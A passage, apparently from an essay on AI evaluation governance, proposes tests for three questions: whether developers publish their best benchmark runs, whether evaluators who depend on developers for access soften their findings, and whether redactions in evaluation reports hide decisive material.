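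A better test would be to pick 50 published scores at random and rerun each with the developer's exact configuration, which developers would have to disclose in full. If the two sets of results differed only by chance, about half of the reruns would score lower than the published figures. The probability of 33 or more scoring lower would be under 2%, so that result would be good evidence that developers publish their luckier runs.

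People also disagree about whether evaluators who depend on a developer for access go easier on it. To test this, two teams could examine the same transcripts, one hoping to be invited back and the other with guaranteed funding and no future work with the company. If their conclusions differed consistently over many cases, Bak-Coleman's criticism would be right, and central funding would be worth its cost. Transluce's record of approved and declined requests will help show how much a developer restricts what evaluators see, but it can't show whether evaluators softened their conclusions.

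Secrecy is the hardest issue to settle, because the public cannot judge evidence it has not seen. A second institute with full access could review the redacted reports and publish how often the missing material would have changed readers' conclusions. The Commission now has the legal power to obtain much of this material from developers. If such a review showed that redactions rarely mattered, private checks by governments would deserve more trust. If redactions often mattered, the Forum would have a strong argument for its time limit on them.
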